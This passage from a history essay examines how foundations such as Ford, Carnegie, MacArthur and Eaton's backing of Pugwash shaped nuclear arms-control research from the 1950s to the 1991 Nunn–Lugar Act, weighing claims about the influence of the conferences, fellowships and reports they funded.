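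By then Eaton was about to receive the Lenin Peace Prize, and his office had described him in a conference volume as the movement's founder. The committee decided to weaken its ties with Eaton without an open break. It took the secretarial work away from Royon and resolved to write "a true history of Pugwash". That autumn the three American members went further and published a letter in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch edited, and in major newspapers. They wrote that Eaton had neither initiated the conferences nor determined their content, and that in future he could attend only as a guest. In his official history of 1962, Rotblat traced the conferences back through the manifesto to the atomic scientists of the 1940s, denied any connection with Eaton's other meetings, and presented Eaton as one of several people who might have paid.

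The grantees overruled their funder on the agenda. Eaton had given money, staff, a building and the name, but he got little of the programme he wanted. His one firm condition had concerned the venue, and after the first conference he could press his views only through publicity and persuasion. Topchiev thought there would have been no meetings without Eaton, and Sachse agrees.

The scientists were also thinking about other donors. Early in 1960 they had asked the Ford Foundation to support the organisation and a planned conference in India, and Ford had refused. One explanation recorded in the committee's papers was that "Pugwash is too political for Ford", and another was that Eaton already seemed to be funding it adequately. In June the committee noted that Eaton's statements made it hard to win grants from American foundations. Fear of anti-communist attacks during the presidential election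 probably mattered more, but Ford's preferences had begun to affect Pugwash before Ford gave it any money.

### The cost of doing without Eaton

The break left the American group, US Pugwash, short of money for years. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, gives figures from a study by the historian Paul Rubinson. The group's leaders estimated that they needed $50,000 for 1963, or about $410,000 in 2019 prices. In most years they made do with roughly half that. In 1964 the group took in $21,000 and spent all but $500.

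In October 1965 the Pugwash group was close to running out of money. It had taken in $27,794 that year and had $12,418 left. It expected another $5,000 from the Christopher Reynolds Foundation but faced $26,450 in expenses, leaving it about $9,000 short. The Ford Foundation eased the problem in 1965 and 1966 with support that was tiny by its standards, at one point about $20,000 a year. By the end of March 1966 the group had $45,000 on hand.

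Pugwash's shortage of money affected who could attend its meetings. Each national group paid for its own scientists' travel, and the central committee could add to this only when it had funds, so fewer people came from remote countries. The organisation also went for years without a proper central office.

It even asked Eaton for money again. In 1967 John Voss of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, who was raising money for a conference at Ronneby in Sweden, asked a colleague whether Eaton was among the "untouchables", then asked Eaton for $10,000. US Pugwash still seeks foundation money for its general costs, and in December 2025 it received a two-year grant for them, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *US Pugwash* (2025).

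### Did Ford change who attended?

Ford was giving US Pugwash $20,000 a year, almost as much as the group's whole income in 1964, so it could have asked for a lot in return. Karnofsky mentions no conditions on the money. Attendance shifted towards people governments trusted, but about five years before Ford's money arrived.

Pugwash gained closer ties to the US government with the Moscow conference of late 1960. The Americans had twice failed to assemble a delegation that was both friendly to Pugwash and close to the government, and the organisers had postponed the meeting until after the US election. Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow attended, and both soon became advisers to President Kennedy. Later conferences drew the physicists Hans Bethe and Isidor Rabi, as well as George Kistiakowsky, who had been Eisenhower's science adviser and had told Rabinowitch in March 1960 that he was "not at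 all sure" the conferences were worth much. The British government, which had once regarded the meetings as a communist front, backed two of them in 1962 and tried to influence who went.

Eaton noticed the difference and complained to the American group in 1966 that "aggressively anti-communist" scientists, some of them associated with the CIA, had gained influence with each conference. Bernard Feld, the physicist who by then chaired US Pugwash, thought the complaint absurd. Leaving aside the claim about the CIA, Eaton was right about how the conferences were changing, but the scientists had chosen that change themselves.

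Rubinson's chapter in Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020) contains much clearer evidence of pressure from the State Department. At Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia in September 1964, a working group unanimously opposed an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Llewellyn Thompson, the department's ambassador for Soviet affairs, told Feld that the conference had served Soviet propaganda. British diplomats heard in 1965 that the department had considered cutting off funds. At the Venice conference that spring, Feld took what he called "the 'establishment' attitude" more than usual because he felt people in Washington were treating the meeting as a test. Thompson complained about the Venice statements too.

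When Ford's grants arrived, the group's chairman was already moderating his behaviour to please officials. The grants did not stop the conferences from criticising American policy. A statement from a later meeting, at Nice, called complete American withdrawal from Vietnam a "necessary condition" for peace. This evidence suggests that Ford mainly helped the leaders continue on a course they had already chosen. Its refusal in 1960 had probably influenced them more than its later grants did.

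### The Soviet–American study group

Since 1963, Ford had also funded the Soviet–American Disarmament Study Group, a narrower series of meetings between specialists from the two superpowers. Paul Doty, who led the American side, had attended the first Pugwash conference and served on a disarmament advisory committee for Eisenhower.

A two-country group suited problems that only those countries could settle, such as limits on missile defences. It also left out the other national delegations, whose support for joint resolutions had helped to irritate the State Department. But this meant that scientists from other countries that a superpower war might destroy could not take part.

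McGeorge Bundy became president of the Ford Foundation in 1966. As Kennedy's national security adviser, he had opposed the physicist Leo Szilard's proposal for informal talks with Soviet scientists. Szilard was a fierce critic of American nuclear policy and dealt with Khrushchev on his own initiative. Doty was a much safer prospect, because he had taught at Harvard while Bundy was a dean there and his colleagues advised presidents.

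Personal trust can't be the whole explanation, because Bundy also refused Doty and Wiesner when they cabled from Karlovy Vary in September 1964 to ask for a message of greeting from President Johnson. He replied that Pugwash would survive without the "banality" of another official blessing. A State Department official had warned him that a message might hurt Johnson in an election year, "because of congressional criticisms of Pugwashery". In the White House, Bundy had to consider Congress, and an unofficial conversation might interfere with a negotiation for which the president was responsible. At the Ford Foundation he had neither worry, and he probably saw the same kind of conversation as a useful supplement to diplomacy.

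Bundy also inherited the arrangement, since Ford had been paying for the Soviet–American project for about three years when he arrived. Szilard had died in 1964, so Bundy never had to decide as a donor whether to back him. But Doty probably had easier access to foundation money because he could offer Ford a group with standing in Washington, which an independent critic like Szilard would have found hard to match.

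### Claims of influence

British Pugwash (2025) writes that the conferences "have been widely credited with laying the foundations" for the 1963 test ban, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. But Christiansen and Simonen (2025) call Pugwash's impact on world politics "modest".

Rubinson's review, from which Karnofsky took his figures, has helped to spread the favourable view. Open Philanthropy commissioned it as part of a series on the history of giving and recommended $265,833 to the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, for the series. Coefficient Giving still lists the Pugwash review among its case studies. Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, thought the review made "a fairly strong case" that Pugwash had influenced national and international politics. He found it particularly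 interesting as an example of philanthropy reducing a global catastrophic risk.

A funder that hopes to reduce such risks with grants has an interest in finding that earlier grants did so cheaply. But Rubinson, according to Sachse, has argued elsewhere that scientists on both sides, including those at Pugwash, helped to keep deterrence dominant and to make a complete test ban impossible. Karnofsky, too, pointed out that he had seen a literature review and not a detailed case study. He added that the lesson might not carry over to 2019, when a comparable series of conferences would have little trouble raising $500,000 a year.

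#### The 1963 test ban

Nine of the first eleven Pugwash conferences covered some aspect of a test ban, and much of the discussion was about inspection. After attending the second, Wiesner told Eisenhower's science advisers that a ban would not endanger national security. After the Moscow conference, he told the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a ban. In a 1987 letter, quoted in Rubinson's chapter in Kraft and Sachse, he wrote that his Pugwash contacts had been "very important to me in my effort to achieve a nuclear test-ban".

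Another Kennedy official, Carl Kaysen, remembered Wiesner as "a driving force" on the issue, which supports the claim that Wiesner mattered. But the evidence that Pugwash mattered to him comes largely from his own letter, written 24 years after the treaty. Governments also communicated through official talks in Geneva, under way since 1958, and through the magazine editor Norman Cousins, who acted as a private go-between for Kennedy and Khrushchev.

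The terms of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty also limit how much credit Pugwash deserves for it. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they were hardest to detect. The governments had avoided the inspection problem that the scientists had worked so hard on. Pugwash may well have helped the two sides understand each other, but its technical work did not produce the agreement that many of its members wanted.

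#### The ABM Treaty

The case for influence on missile defence is stronger, because it involves a specific idea and named people who spread it. *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989) describes conversations in 1964 in which American scientists told Soviet colleagues that missile defences would fail against a determined opponent and speed up the arms race, and proposed a treaty to limit them.

Their argument was counterintuitive because a defence seems to threaten nobody, but the earlier example of two countries with 100 missiles each in silos shows how it could. If one country can shoot down 80 missiles and strikes first, it can stop every missile its rival has left. If it waits and the rival attacks with all 100, 20 will get through. Striking first therefore looks safer at the slightest suspicion. The rival can restore its position by putting another 100 missiles in silos. A first strike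 would then leave it with 180 missiles, 100 of which would get past the defence. The arms race becomes more expensive, and neither country gains lasting protection.

According to von Hippel, two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, later helped persuade their government of this view. At the Glassboro summit in June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still argued for missile defences when the Americans proposed limits. The delay doesn't disprove the scientists' influence, but other causes could also explain the change, including the cost of the systems and doubts about whether they would work.

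Von Hippel, an American physicist, worked with Soviet scientists on arms control himself, and the review that Karnofsky summarised also relies on people closely involved in the negotiations. Archival research provides a partial check. Kubbig (1998) found that previously unexamined sources confirmed the conferences' importance as a forum but also revealed their limits. Some of the credit may belong to Doty's study group, which drew on many of the same people. The evidence fits Adler's account of how arms control reached Moscow fairly well, with Pugwash helping to spread an American idea that it did not originate.

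This example also benefits from hindsight. Historians study the 1964 talks closely because a treaty followed eight years later. They have less reason to reconstruct conversations between physicists that led nowhere, so the successes alone can't show how often such meetings worked.

#### Gorbachev

The claim about Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, depends most heavily on testimony. According to Karnofsky, Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. The review names two advisers who could have passed on this influence, Georgii Arbatov and the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, who had attended Pugwash conferences. Velikhov's attendance makes the claim plausible, but it doesn't show that he would have given different advice if he hadn't gone.

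Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, cite similar praise from Helmut Schmidt, the former West German chancellor. Schmidt's tribute is a letter in Rotblat's papers, and their source for Gorbachev's is a film about Rotblat. Politicians tend to be generous in tributes. The historian Lawrence Wittner also thinks the antinuclear movement heavily influenced Gorbachev, but he means the whole movement, including the mass protests that Pugwash's leaders had avoided.

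## 1973–1990: University centres, fellowships and the fear of nuclear war

Most of the scientists who met their Soviet counterparts in the 1950s and 1960s had begun their careers during the Second World War. By the early 1970s few younger people were joining them, partly because the Vietnam War had discouraged many from working on US security policy. Paul Doty, the Harvard chemist, told McGeorge Bundy, the Ford Foundation's president, that this worried him. Ford responded by paying universities to train successors. A decade later, after relations between the superpowers had worsened, the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation started their own programmes. MacArthur spent far more than Ford had and looked for people outside the existing circle.

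### Ford's $4.5 million

In March 1973 Ford's trustees set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on arms control and international security. Steven Miller, a longtime member of the Harvard centre that received most of the money, has reconstructed the programme's origins from documents and reminiscences. In his account, Bundy made the programme a personal priority, avoided the foundation's normal procedures and convened a panel of consultants. Based on the panel's report, Ford approached a few universities that it thought could lead the field. According to a Harvard legend that Miller says might be true, Doty and Bundy sketched the plan on a napkin over martinis in Aspen, Colorado.

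Bundy seems to have bypassed the staff more than the trustees, who still voted on the money. Arms control also reached the trustees through the usual process that month, in the Ford Foundation's review of transatlantic relations, *Europe and the United States in a changing world* (1973). But Bundy's method was fast because it relied on people he already knew. Doty helped to conceive the programme and then ran its largest grantee. A university without contacts at Ford had no obvious way to apply.

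Harvard received $3 million, two thirds of the total, and Cornell received $400,000 over five years. MIT and the Graduate Institute of International Studies in Geneva also received grants in the first round. Carl Kaysen, the former Kennedy official, remembered Stanford as another early recipient. Stanford University's *Third Interim Report to the Ford Foundation* (1977) covers the year from March 1976, so the university's grant probably began in 1974.

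Ford's annual report for 1973 gave two aims: to train scholars and scientists who could offer expert guidance on arms control, and "replenishment of the intellectual capital of fundamental concepts and doctrines in the field". The word "replenishment" implies that the existing ideas were sound and mainly needed new people to carry them on. Neither aim mentioned examining whether the generation of 1960 had been right about deterrence.

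### Harvard and Cornell

Harvard spent most of its money on fellowships. It supported eleven graduate and postdoctoral fellows in the first year and 21 in the second, and Doty led a directing staff of four. More than 400 people held fellowships there over the next 25 years. Ashton Carter, who later directed the centre, became US secretary of defense.

In 1977 Ford gave another $4 million to turn the Harvard programme into a permanent Center for Science and International Affairs, according to The Harvard Crimson's *4 Million Granted to Kennedy School*. In *A 4 Million Vote of Confidence*, Ira Jackson, an associate dean, said the endowment meant the centre would not have to do "job shop" studies for the government or live on "soft" annual grants. By endowing the centre, Ford also gave up the influence a funder has each time a grant comes up for renewal.

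Cornell's Peace Studies Program was three years old when Ford's money arrived. Its founder, the chemist Franklin Long, had advised Eisenhower and helped to run the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. President Nixon later rejected his nomination to head the National Science Foundation after learning that he opposed missile defences. In the programme's first project, physicists and political scientists studied the US air war in Indochina, using open sources to estimate civilian casualties and lasting environmental damage. The researchers opposed the war, but American military academies put their 1972 book on reading lists.

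Among the centres Ford funded, only Cornell's had "peace" in its name, a word its founders chose deliberately. Its best-known members, such as the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Kurt Gottfried, criticised the arms race from outside government. Cornell's location may have contributed to this, as Ithaca, New York, has no railway station and few flights, and Cornell professors spent less time in Washington than their colleagues at Harvard.

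The same Ford programme therefore supported a centre that trained future officials and another known for critics of the arms race. This is some evidence that Ford let its grantees set their own direction, especially as it gave Cornell further funding in 1978. But the two groups already differed when Ford chose them, and Ford gave Harvard seven and a half times as much. A funder that divides its money this way will train many more insiders than critics, even if it never rejects a critic. Long was also not much of an outsider, as he had advised the government for years.

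The 1978 grant was meant to make Cornell's programme permanent. Ford offered $500,000 for an endowment if the university added $250,000, and the fund began at $750,000. Cornell also agreed to give the programme a further $30,000 a year, and to raise this sum to offset inflation as its own budget grew. If the endowment paid out 5% a year, it would have yielded $37,500. With Cornell's $30,000, the programme would have received $67,500 a year, compared with $80,000 a year under the first grant.

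Cornell never paid it, though it provided some office space and administrative help. Its president, Frank Rhodes, had told Bundy that the university would look for additional endowment. In 1983 a vice president, Robert Barker, drafted a memorandum warning that Cornell might be "delinquent" on that commitment too. Members of the programme later pressed the administration without success. Bundy had left Ford in 1979, and there is no sign that his successors tried to enforce the agreement. Because Ford had already handed over the endowment, it could not withhold the money as it could have with an annual grant.

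### Carnegie and MacArthur

David Hamburg, a psychiatrist, became president of the Carnegie Corporation at the start of 1983 and spent his first year reviewing what it should fund. Carnegie Corporation (2012) recalls a time of high tension, when international dialogue "hardly rose above a murmur". In Carnegie Corporation's *Annual Report 1983* (1983), Hamburg put the avoidance of nuclear war first among four new programmes. The trustees who approved them included senior executives of Exxon, Morgan Stanley and Bankers Trust, as well as the secretary-treasurer of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. Carnegie's investments had also done well, and it planned to give about $20 million across all its programmes in fiscal 1984, roughly $7 million more than the year before.

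Hamburg's approach came from preventive medicine. *A Perspective on Carnegie Corporation's Program 1983-1997* (Hamburg, 1996) later described the shared aim of Carnegie's programmes as preventing "rotten outcomes" by identifying what raises the risk of a disaster and acting on it early. For nuclear war, this meant studying how crises begin, how leaders make decisions under pressure, and what the behavioural sciences could add to negotiation. Because missiles were in silos, each side had to be more suspicious of the other before striking first looked safer, and Hamburg wanted research on how to keep suspicion below that level.

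He described the likely effects of a nuclear war at length, including the new theory of nuclear winter, and admitted that deterrence depended on the threat being real. But he wrote that neither abolishing the weapons nor handing them to an international authority was possible "in the foreseeable future". The programme sought "a wide range of perspectives" on reducing the danger, though its president had already set aside the most radical one. His judgement was common in 1983, and he based it on the mistrust between sovereign states. A scholar who wanted to study how states might overcome that mistrust could probably have found a place in the programme, and more easily than one who wanted to plan for a world without the weapons.

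The MacArthur Foundation in Chicago set up its peace and security programme in 1984. Jerome Wiesner, a board member and former science adviser to President Kennedy, led the effort. He recruited Ruth Adams, who had attended the first Pugwash conference and had long edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. According to the foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*, Wiesner, Adams and their advisers spent much of the first year debating whether to concentrate on nuclear weapons or also address the underlying causes of war. They decided to keep the programme flexible and to seek ideas from many disciplines.

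In seven years Adams helped give $133 million to 655 recipients, an average of about $200,000 each. The recipients ranged from Harvard and Cornell to Daniel Ellsberg, the former RAND analyst who had leaked the Pentagon Papers. She encouraged work in anthropology, sociology and literature, fields that had contributed little to the study of nuclear weapons.

The established centres also received funding. Harvard's centre received some of its first MacArthur money in 1984, and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, received seven grants by the end of 1989. The last of these supported research that later contributed to the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991. In January 1985 MacArthur promised $750,000 to three Harvard projects, including $300,000 for graduate research. Henry Rosovsky, a senior Harvard professor, predicted in The Harvard Crimson's *International Studies Gets Funding Lift* that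 funding for the subject was "about to experience a renaissance".

People also moved between foundations and the institutions they funded. Graham Allison was the incoming dean of Harvard's Kennedy School when it received Ford's endowment in 1977. A later Carnegie Corporation *Annual Report* lists him as the foundation's scholar-in-residence.

Smaller donors widened the choice of funders. Sally Lilienthal founded the Ploughshares Fund in San Francisco in 1981 to collect gifts from many people and pass them on to groups working against nuclear war, so it depended on continuing donations rather than one family's fortune. According to *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013), the W. Alton Jones Foundation joined Carnegie and MacArthur in paying for experiments by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, on how to verify limits on nuclear weapons. MacArthur also paid for American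 scientists and environmentalists to take measurements aboard a Soviet warship carrying cruise missiles. John Holdren, then a MacArthur board member, doubted that anyone else would have funded the trip.

### Fellowships and "rude questions"

Wiesner wanted young scholars because he expected them to ask "rude questions" that their elders would have to answer. Kennette Benedict, who later directed the MacArthur programme, recalled the phrase in *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking*, which she wrote with Platz and Schlater. She said the field had felt "stuck in this singular mindset", with policy focused on deterrence and few newcomers to challenge it.

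MacArthur supported newcomers in three ways. It funded fellowships at major universities, where the existing centres could choose and supervise the fellows. It paid the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), a New York body that supports research across the social sciences, to run fellowships for scholars elsewhere. It also made research and writing grants directly to individuals, including journalists, activists and independent analysts.

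The SSRC fellowships mattered because a committee of the council chose the fellows, rather than the heads of the leading arms control centres. It awarded dissertation and postdoctoral fellowships on "peace and security in a changing world", with no restriction on citizenship or residence. The title left room for subjects other than the balance between American and Soviet missiles. An anthropologist might ask how weapons scientists come to see their work as normal, or a sociologist why a military organisation plans for some effects of a bomb and ignores others. Neither question would have fitted easily into a programme meant to sustain existing doctrines. A fellowship also let a young researcher spend a year or two on such a question before having to persuade a political science department that it belonged to the field.

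Individual grants could support work on subjects that governments preferred to leave alone. Avner Cohen's history *Israel and the Bomb* (1998) began with one such grant. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and successive US governments have avoided discussing them, so Cohen would have had trouble finding a government sponsor. In the National Security Archive's *Foundation Support*, he thanks nine foundations, including Carnegie and Ploughshares, for funding his eight years of work on the book.

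The fellowships' effect on the field as a whole is uncertain, partly because much of the evidence comes from people who gave or received the money. George Lopez, who helped to create the peace studies institute at the University of Notre Dame and later received a grant, praised the MacArthur Foundation for looking beyond "the same academic stars". Fellows in a consortium that MacArthur funded from 1993 told Stanford News that the consortium had widened the scope or methods of their research. Some beneficiaries took a more conventional path, such as Bonnie Jenkins, who did research at Harvard with MacArthur support and later became the State Department's under secretary for arms control.

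There are few independent assessments of the foundations' influence. Michal Onderco, a political scientist at Erasmus University Rotterdam, interviewed more than 40 activists, scholars and funders about nuclear risk. *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Onderco, 2025) describes comprehensive evaluations of philanthropic funding as "remarkably scarce". When Soskis, a historian, looked into Carnegie and MacArthur, many of his sources credited the foundations with seeding the field in the 1980s but gave too little detail to show how they had shaped it. A better evaluation would compare the later work of SSRC fellows with that of applicants who narrowly missed a fellowship. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell whether the fellowships led people to new questions or supported work they already planned to do.

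An essay in the Social Science Research Council's *Items* (1994) argued that Cold War aims, such as knowing the adversary, had motivated much of the foundation and federal funding for international studies and had affected which programmes existed. MacArthur's fellowships were less closely tied to those aims, but the foundation had still started them because of the American–Soviet conflict.

### Did arms control codify the arms race?

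Alva Myrdal, who led Sweden's delegation at the Geneva disarmament talks for about a decade, argued in *The Game of Disarmament* (1976) that the superpowers' agreements had codified the arms race without ending it. Both countries kept adding to arsenals of tens of thousands of weapons while they negotiated. Myrdal was criticising governments, but others have extended her argument to the foundations. They argue that Ford and its successors made arms control the respectable subject of study, and so helped to make disarmament look naive.

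The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) illustrate her point. Their 1972 interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers on each side but did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry. In the earlier example, two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and a warhead has only a 20% chance of destroying a silo, so a full attack leaves the victim with 80 missiles.

Suppose a treaty limits both countries to 100 missiles, and each puts three warheads on every missile. The attacker can aim three warheads at each silo, which has about a 51% chance of surviving (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The victim is left with about 51 missiles, so striking first looks safer once a leader thinks an attack is more than 51% likely, down from 80%. With ten warheads on each missile, the threshold falls to about 11%. Both countries have kept to the treaty but have far more warheads and more reason to fear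 a surprise attack, so the treaty fails by the arms controllers' own standard of stability as well as by Myrdal's.

Some of Ford's grantees accepted a good part of this criticism. In Stanford University's 1977 report to the foundation, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg wrote that SALT's numerical limits had led "at best to an acceleration of qualitative advances in weapons technology". At worst, he thought, they had set a minimum size for the arsenals as well as a maximum. Lederberg also responded to Hedley Bull, a scholar of international relations, who objected that bargains between superpowers protect the existing distribution of power at the expense of smaller states. Lederberg replied that in less stable times the great powers had taken what they wanted from weaker countries.

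Lederberg's main defence was that negotiating had value in itself. Years of negotiation might teach each side what the other needed for its security, and make leaders at home think seriously about limits they would otherwise ignore. This claim was more modest than saying that SALT had restrained the arms race, and it was hard to test. He acknowledged that critics read Soviet doctrine as preparation for fighting a nuclear war, and that analysts had very limited tools to decide who was right.

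Much of the disagreement depends on what one compares the treaties with. Myrdal compared them with disarmament and found them badly inadequate. Their defenders compared them with an arms race that had no agreed limits, inspection rules or regular contact between the superpowers, so even a weak treaty may have helped. Events in the 1980s fit parts of both arguments. In 1987 the superpowers agreed to destroy all their land-based intermediate-range missiles, which showed that real reductions were possible, as Myrdal had insisted. The agreement relied on detailed verification, which the negotiators and their advisers had spent decades learning about. It also depended on Gorbachev's change of policy, which the theories on neither side of the debate had predicted.

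Conservatives made nearly the opposite complaint about the foundations. Some believed the United States could win an arms race and would give up its advantage by negotiating. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Making Philanthropy Safe for the World* later accused the leading funders of funding a "highly politicized agenda" built on treaties and international law. Most large funders in the field did favour arms control and international cooperation, although the conservative Smith Richardson Foundation was an exception.

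In defence of the foundations, Arms Control Wonk's *The Gift of Giving* (2012) argues that nearly every big success in arms control, disarmament and nonproliferation began with outside groups or academics working on grants. The article discloses its author's conflict of interest. Even if the claim is right, the argument leaves out grants that failed and doesn't answer Myrdal's question about whether these were the right successes to aim for.

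### The freeze movement and missile defence

The nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s called on both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Its proposal was simpler than SALT and would have prevented either side from building the extra warheads in the example. Many arms controllers disliked it because it treated all weapons alike. A freeze would have stopped the construction of submarines that made a first strike less tempting, as well as missiles that made one more tempting.

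Pasic describes foundations' support for grassroots peace movements as substantial, and according to Lopez, some of the people who had created and led the freeze campaign received individual grants from MacArthur. The John Merck Fund, a smaller foundation, supported the Institute for Defense and Disarmament Studies, whose founder, Randall Forsberg, had written the freeze proposal. The fund's *Grant Program Disarmament* lists money for the institute's annual survey of world military forces and a grant to Musicians Against Nuclear Arms for the antinuclear movement's educational projects.

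Grants for surveys, education and individual writers were also legally safer for foundations than grants to the campaign itself. The movement worked largely through ballot measures and resolutions in Congress, and US tax law penalises private foundations for grants earmarked to influence legislation. This probably led foundations to fund the movement's research and teaching, whatever they thought of its demands.

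The Merck fund also backed work on "alternative defense", the idea of reducing arsenals internationally to the level needed for defence alone. From 1988, according to the John Merck Fund's *Disarmament Grantmaking*, the fund broadened its programme to include advocates of smaller arsenals and tighter control of nuclear materials. Some funding was therefore available for ideas that the large foundations considered unrealistic, though usually from smaller donors.

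Critics of missile defence had more success. In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, which opponents called Star Wars, to shoot down Soviet missiles. Several Cornell physicists argued that the system would not work and that trying to build it would be dangerous, because this would upset the nuclear balance and block arms reductions. They and colleagues at the University of Illinois organised a national pledge to refuse money for the research. By 1987 more than half of the physicists in the country's top 20 physics departments had signed.

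Several physicists with MacArthur support combined this sort of activism with research on nuclear policy, and the foundation did not lose interest when they opposed a sitting president's favourite weapons project. The MacArthur Foundation's *Cornell University, Judith Reppy Institute for Peace and Conflict Studies* lists five more grants to the Cornell programme between 1994 and 2013, worth $4.46 million. The independence reading of foundations predicts such renewals, but the physicists were disagreeing with the government, not with their funder. Their case against Star Wars closely resembled the one that American scientists had put to Soviet colleagues in 1964, and Wiesner and Adams, who came from the same circle, had started MacArthur's programme.

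## 1991: How foundation-funded research reached the Nunn–Lugar Act

The arms control theory of 1960 dealt with two governments that each had firm control of their missiles. By the autumn of 1991 the Soviet government was losing control of its territory, and Americans who had spent decades worrying about a Soviet attack began to ask who would guard the weapons if the country broke up. In December the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act let the Pentagon spend part of its budget on securing and destroying the weapons. It is usually called the Nunn–Lugar Act after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican. Admirers of nuclear philanthropy cite the act more often than any other case because senators heard the findings of a foundation-funded report days before they voted.

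### Nuclear weapons in four countries

Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, put the Soviet stockpile at 25,000 to 30,000 nuclear weapons. He said on television in December 1991 that even if the Soviets kept control of 99% of them, as many as 250 could go missing. *Nunn-Lugar 25th Anniversary Shows Cooperative Security Worked* (Blanton and Savranskaya, 2016) includes a secret CIA list from September 1991 showing 3,429 strategic warheads outside Russia. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had the world's third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear arsenals.

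The weapons in Russia were also a worry. According to a US embassy cable of 1994, Soviet nuclear sites had relied for security on the secret police and on isolating their staff, and lacked protective measures that American sites used. These gaps became much more dangerous once police controls weakened and the staff went unpaid. Two of Russia's main weapons centres failed to pay salaries for July 1993. An employee might sell nuclear material, or a weapons designer might take a job in Iran or North Korea.

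The Act authorised American help with transporting, storing and destroying Soviet weapons of mass destruction and preventing their spread. It let the secretary of defense move $400 million from other Pentagon programmes, which had to make cuts because the Act provided no new money.

### August to November 1991

Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, had worried about nuclear security since the 1970s. At a White House forum in 1995, he recalled touring American nuclear sites in Germany twenty years earlier, when a guard handed him a note asking to talk in private. Nunn learned that some of the men guarding the weapons were on drugs. In the early 1980s he asked the Strategic Air Command whether each superpower could tell who had fired one or two missiles at it. The Soviet Union turned out to be much worse at this than the United States, and Nunn concluded that Soviet weakness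 could endanger Americans.

Senator Sam Nunn was at a conference in Budapest in August 1991 when hardliners in Moscow detained Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup failed within days. Andrei Kokoshin, a Soviet defence analyst who had rushed home from the conference, telephoned Nunn and urged him to come to Moscow. Nunn went, and asked Gorbachev whether he had kept full control of the nuclear arsenal during his captivity. In *Sen. Sam Nunn*, an interview with Budjeryn (2017), Nunn said it was the first time in their various meetings that Gorbachev had not answered him. Nunn and his staff began working on a plan during the flight home.

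Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, had proposed $1 billion in humanitarian aid. He and Nunn combined their ideas in an amendment to the annual defence bill. Besides food aid and help with dismantling weapons, it covered the conversion of arms factories, environmental clean-up, and housing for discharged Soviet officers. Polls showed that Americans opposed direct aid to the Soviet Union, and the White House gave the plan little support. Members of Congress also complained that neither chamber's original bill had included it. Nunn and Aspin withdrew the amendment on 13 November.

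Six days later David Hamburg, the Carnegie Corporation's president, brought Nunn and Lugar together with Ashton Carter of Harvard, William Perry of Stanford and John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution. Carter presented *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a report he had written with Harvard colleagues. It described how the Soviet system for controlling nuclear weapons could break down amid revolution and secession, and recommended an American assistance programme. Carter stayed after the meeting to draft a bill with three Senate aides.

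On 21 November Carter repeated the briefing over breakfast to 16 senators from both parties. In a speech published by the Department of Defense, he said his assistant, Laura Holgate, had flown down with the analysis the night before. Carter argued that a system for guarding nuclear weapons depends on people and routines as well as equipment, so it can be no more stable than the society around it. On 25 November the Senate approved the new amendment by 86 votes to 8. The House soon approved it too, and President George H. W. Bush signed the bill on 12 December, about two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved.

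Nunn and Lugar said they had never seen opinion in the Senate change so abruptly. Soskis writes that several senators who had voted against the Nunn–Aspin amendment changed their votes. By Nunn's account, however, the amendment never came to a vote, and members had rejected it in speeches on the floor. They changed their position within two weeks, which was remarkable but easier than reversing a recorded vote.

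### The report, the meetings and the earlier grants

Open Philanthropy commissioned Soskis's 2013 review of the case. He relied mainly on foundation reports, participants' recollections, and a 2010 doctoral thesis by Sara Kutchesfahani of University College London, who had interviewed people involved. He distinguished three ways foundations may have influenced the law. They paid for research that senators used, brought the researchers and senators together, and had supported the researchers' field for more than a decade.

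*Soviet Nuclear Fission* came out of a series of Carnegie grants. According to the Carnegie Corporation, it first asked McGeorge Bundy, the former Ford Foundation president, and two others to chair a Committee on Reducing the Nuclear Danger. It then funded the Prevention of Proliferation Task Force, which produced the report, through grants to Brookings. Nunn remembered Carnegie as the report's funder, while Soskis credits MacArthur as well. In 1989, MacArthur had given Brookings $5 million over five years, which helped Steinbruner and others develop the idea of "cooperative security". They proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union be open about how they secured their weapons and reduce their arsenals together.

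MacArthur's influence on this research is unusually well documented. A Brookings report acknowledged that the foundation's purposes had "been made integral to our research planning". Soskis could not establish, however, whether the researchers on the Harvard study needed grants or could have done it with their universities' support alone. Harvard's centre had an endowment from Ford and could probably have paid for some version of the study, though perhaps not one ready by November.

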